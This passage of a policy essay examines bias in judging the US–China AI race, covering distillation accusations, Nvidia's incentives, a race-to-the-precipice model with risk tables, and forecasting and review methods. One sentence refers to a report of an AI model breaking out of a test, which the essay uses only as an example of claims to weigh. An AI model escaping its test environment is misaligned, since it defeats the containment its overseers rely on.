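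Fudan's article makes one fair point about consistency. The American company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and admitted this only after users spotted Kimi's name. But Moonshot had published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competitors. Anyone troubled by one case and not the other should be able to point to a difference of this kind.

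Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how easily either side could find support for its view of distillation. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, it cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold judging by GPQA Diamond and over a hundredfold judging by MATH. People can quote the MATH figure if they want distillation to explain everything, or the GPQA Diamond figure if they want it to explain little. Epoch gives both, guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute shortage several-fold without eliminating it, and calls its own evidence "shoddy". It also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap with America may be widening. Saying so won't help him sell models, but it could strengthen a request to Beijing for chips.

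#### Chip sellers

Nvidia makes money from having many AI developers. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, explains that it gains from strong open models because a few dominant customers could design their own chips and squeeze its profits. Jensen Huang's praise for Chinese open models fits that interest, and his warnings about Huawei fit Nvidia's interest in selling to China. This doesn't show whether he reasoned his way to these views or chose them for their effect. The difference hardly matters for checking his claims, because shipment records would settle more than knowing his state of mind.

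#### Safety advocates and sceptics

A safety advocate who reads that a model broke out of a test may ask only whether the report could be true. If the same advocate wants a pause, they have a reason to believe that China would keep to one, and may accept too little evidence that it would. Rob Wiblin's overstatement about Mythos was the first kind of error, and he publicly retracted it, which is the behaviour to look for.

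Sceptics make the opposite mistake, and it can pass for rigour. Every impressive score might reflect contamination, a generous scaffold or a lucky run, so a reader who insists on ruling out every such doubt will never have to accept one. Their objections are often good, as Dawson and colleagues' result suggests, but they should examine reports of failure just as closely. A sceptic who doubts a high score because of the scaffold should also consider whether a poor scaffold explains a low one.

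### A model of the race

Beliefs about rivals matter most if they affect how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this effect. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

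A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than losing would be. Against that, it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins become riskier by ε. The team stops cutting when gain and loss balance:

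> s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, and a greater role for skill increases it. The surprise comes when the teams learn more. These are the risks of disaster that the model's formulas give for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
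| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to go faster. When every team has full information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it is less careful when a rival is close behind.

Under that rule, a leader that overestimates its rival takes more risk. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.3, the risk rises to 70%, even if the rival never does anything.

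#### How well the assumptions hold

The most striking result compares knowledge with complete ignorance, but AI developers know a good deal about their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Which of them carries less risk depends on the case. In the bottom row, where there is less enmity and skill matters less, telling everyone everything reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

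The model also has a single finish line and one winner, whereas actual developers release a new AI model every few months, and a company that comes second can still do good business. It treats safety purely as a drawback, but commenters in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggest that a team may need some safety work for its AI to succeed at all, and that the model should include a government regulator. It draws the teams' capabilities independently, although distillation lets a follower gain from the leader's progress, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rival too.

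The model treats enmity as fixed, though in reality it can change. The EA Forum's *AI race* warns that leaders who talk of a winner-take-all contest may worsen the conflict, and that teaching people that ignorance is safer may encourage secrecy that destroys trust. Armstrong and colleagues concede a similar point about secrecy and agreements. This is the main reason not to read the model as an argument for hiding capabilities. Two countries can't verify a limit on AI without knowing something about each other's systems, and without facts each would rely on guesses, such as the 1960 guess of 200 missiles.

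Nobody has tested the model against data from real AI developers. It's best used to show when accurate information can raise risk, not to predict how likely a disaster is.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to be objective does little. Kunda cites several studies in which appeals or payments for accuracy failed to remove a bias, usually because people didn't know a better way to reason. In one, published in 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death penalty studies. Asking readers to be fair and unbiased made no real difference, but asking whether they would have given a study the same rating if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias.

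Anyone can try imagining the reverse case, and it takes little effort. An official reading Anthropic's account of Moonshot could ask whether the same totals, without logs, would be convincing if Moonshot had published them about Anthropic. But most of the evidence for this method comes from students judging issues they could do nothing about, and a person whose job depends on the answer may find the reverse harder to imagine.

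Kunda reports that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgement to others, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. People told afterwards have presumably already read the evidence in a biased way. Agencies should therefore decide who will review an assessment, and by what standard, before any analyst sees the evidence.

#### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts that someone scores later make a bias visible. The usual measure is the Brier score:

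> score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that the next leading Chinese model will trail by more than six months on CAISI's measure. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the analyst scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over enough forecasts, it will become clear if an analyst regularly exaggerates China's strength or weakness.

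The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and about an hour of training in reasoning with probabilities improved their accuracy by roughly 10%. Putting good forecasters into teams helped more. But most of the questions had clear answers within about a year. Scoring can be used to check estimates of a capability lag, which evaluators publish every few months, but not a claim about secret distillation that nobody will ever resolve, or a forecast of a disaster that can happen only once.

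#### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean, so neither side can dismiss the method because it dislikes the result. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI risk in 2023, with 22 people who spent weeks working through their differences. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%. The groups hardly converged, but they identified some nearer-term events that would shift their views.

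That result suggests asking narrow questions. CAISI and DeepSeek would never agree on who is winning, but they could agree on which benchmarks to use and how much each should count. Most of their disagreement over V4 was about those two choices. Neither government has much reason to permit such an agreement, and each side would have to give up the freedom to explain away a bad result.

#### Separating estimators from advocates

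The people who estimate a threat shouldn't be the ones whose budget or policy depends on the estimate. The Gujarat audit trial supports this, and so does the missile gap, where the Air Force had the most to gain and kept its estimates high the longest. But separation isn't always enough. The CIA would not have run the Iraq war, yet it was still wrong about Iraq's weapons because its analysts shared an assumption with the people they advised. Readers also need to see where analysts disagreed, which the public version of the Iraq estimate mostly left out.

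In April 2026 a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had used distillation to extract American models' abilities, and would then authorise sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but concedes that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted, and that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any Chinese laboratory. It values the bill partly because the 180-day assessment would have to address that question.

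The assessment would be an improvement on a memo without names, but the administration would be investigating a charge it had already made, and its decision on sanctions would depend on the result. Congress could instead assign the assessment to a body that has no role in imposing sanctions. It could require that body to publish its dissents and to state in advance what evidence would clear a company. Without that last requirement, a laboratory that left no traces because it had done nothing wrong would look much like one that had hidden them well.
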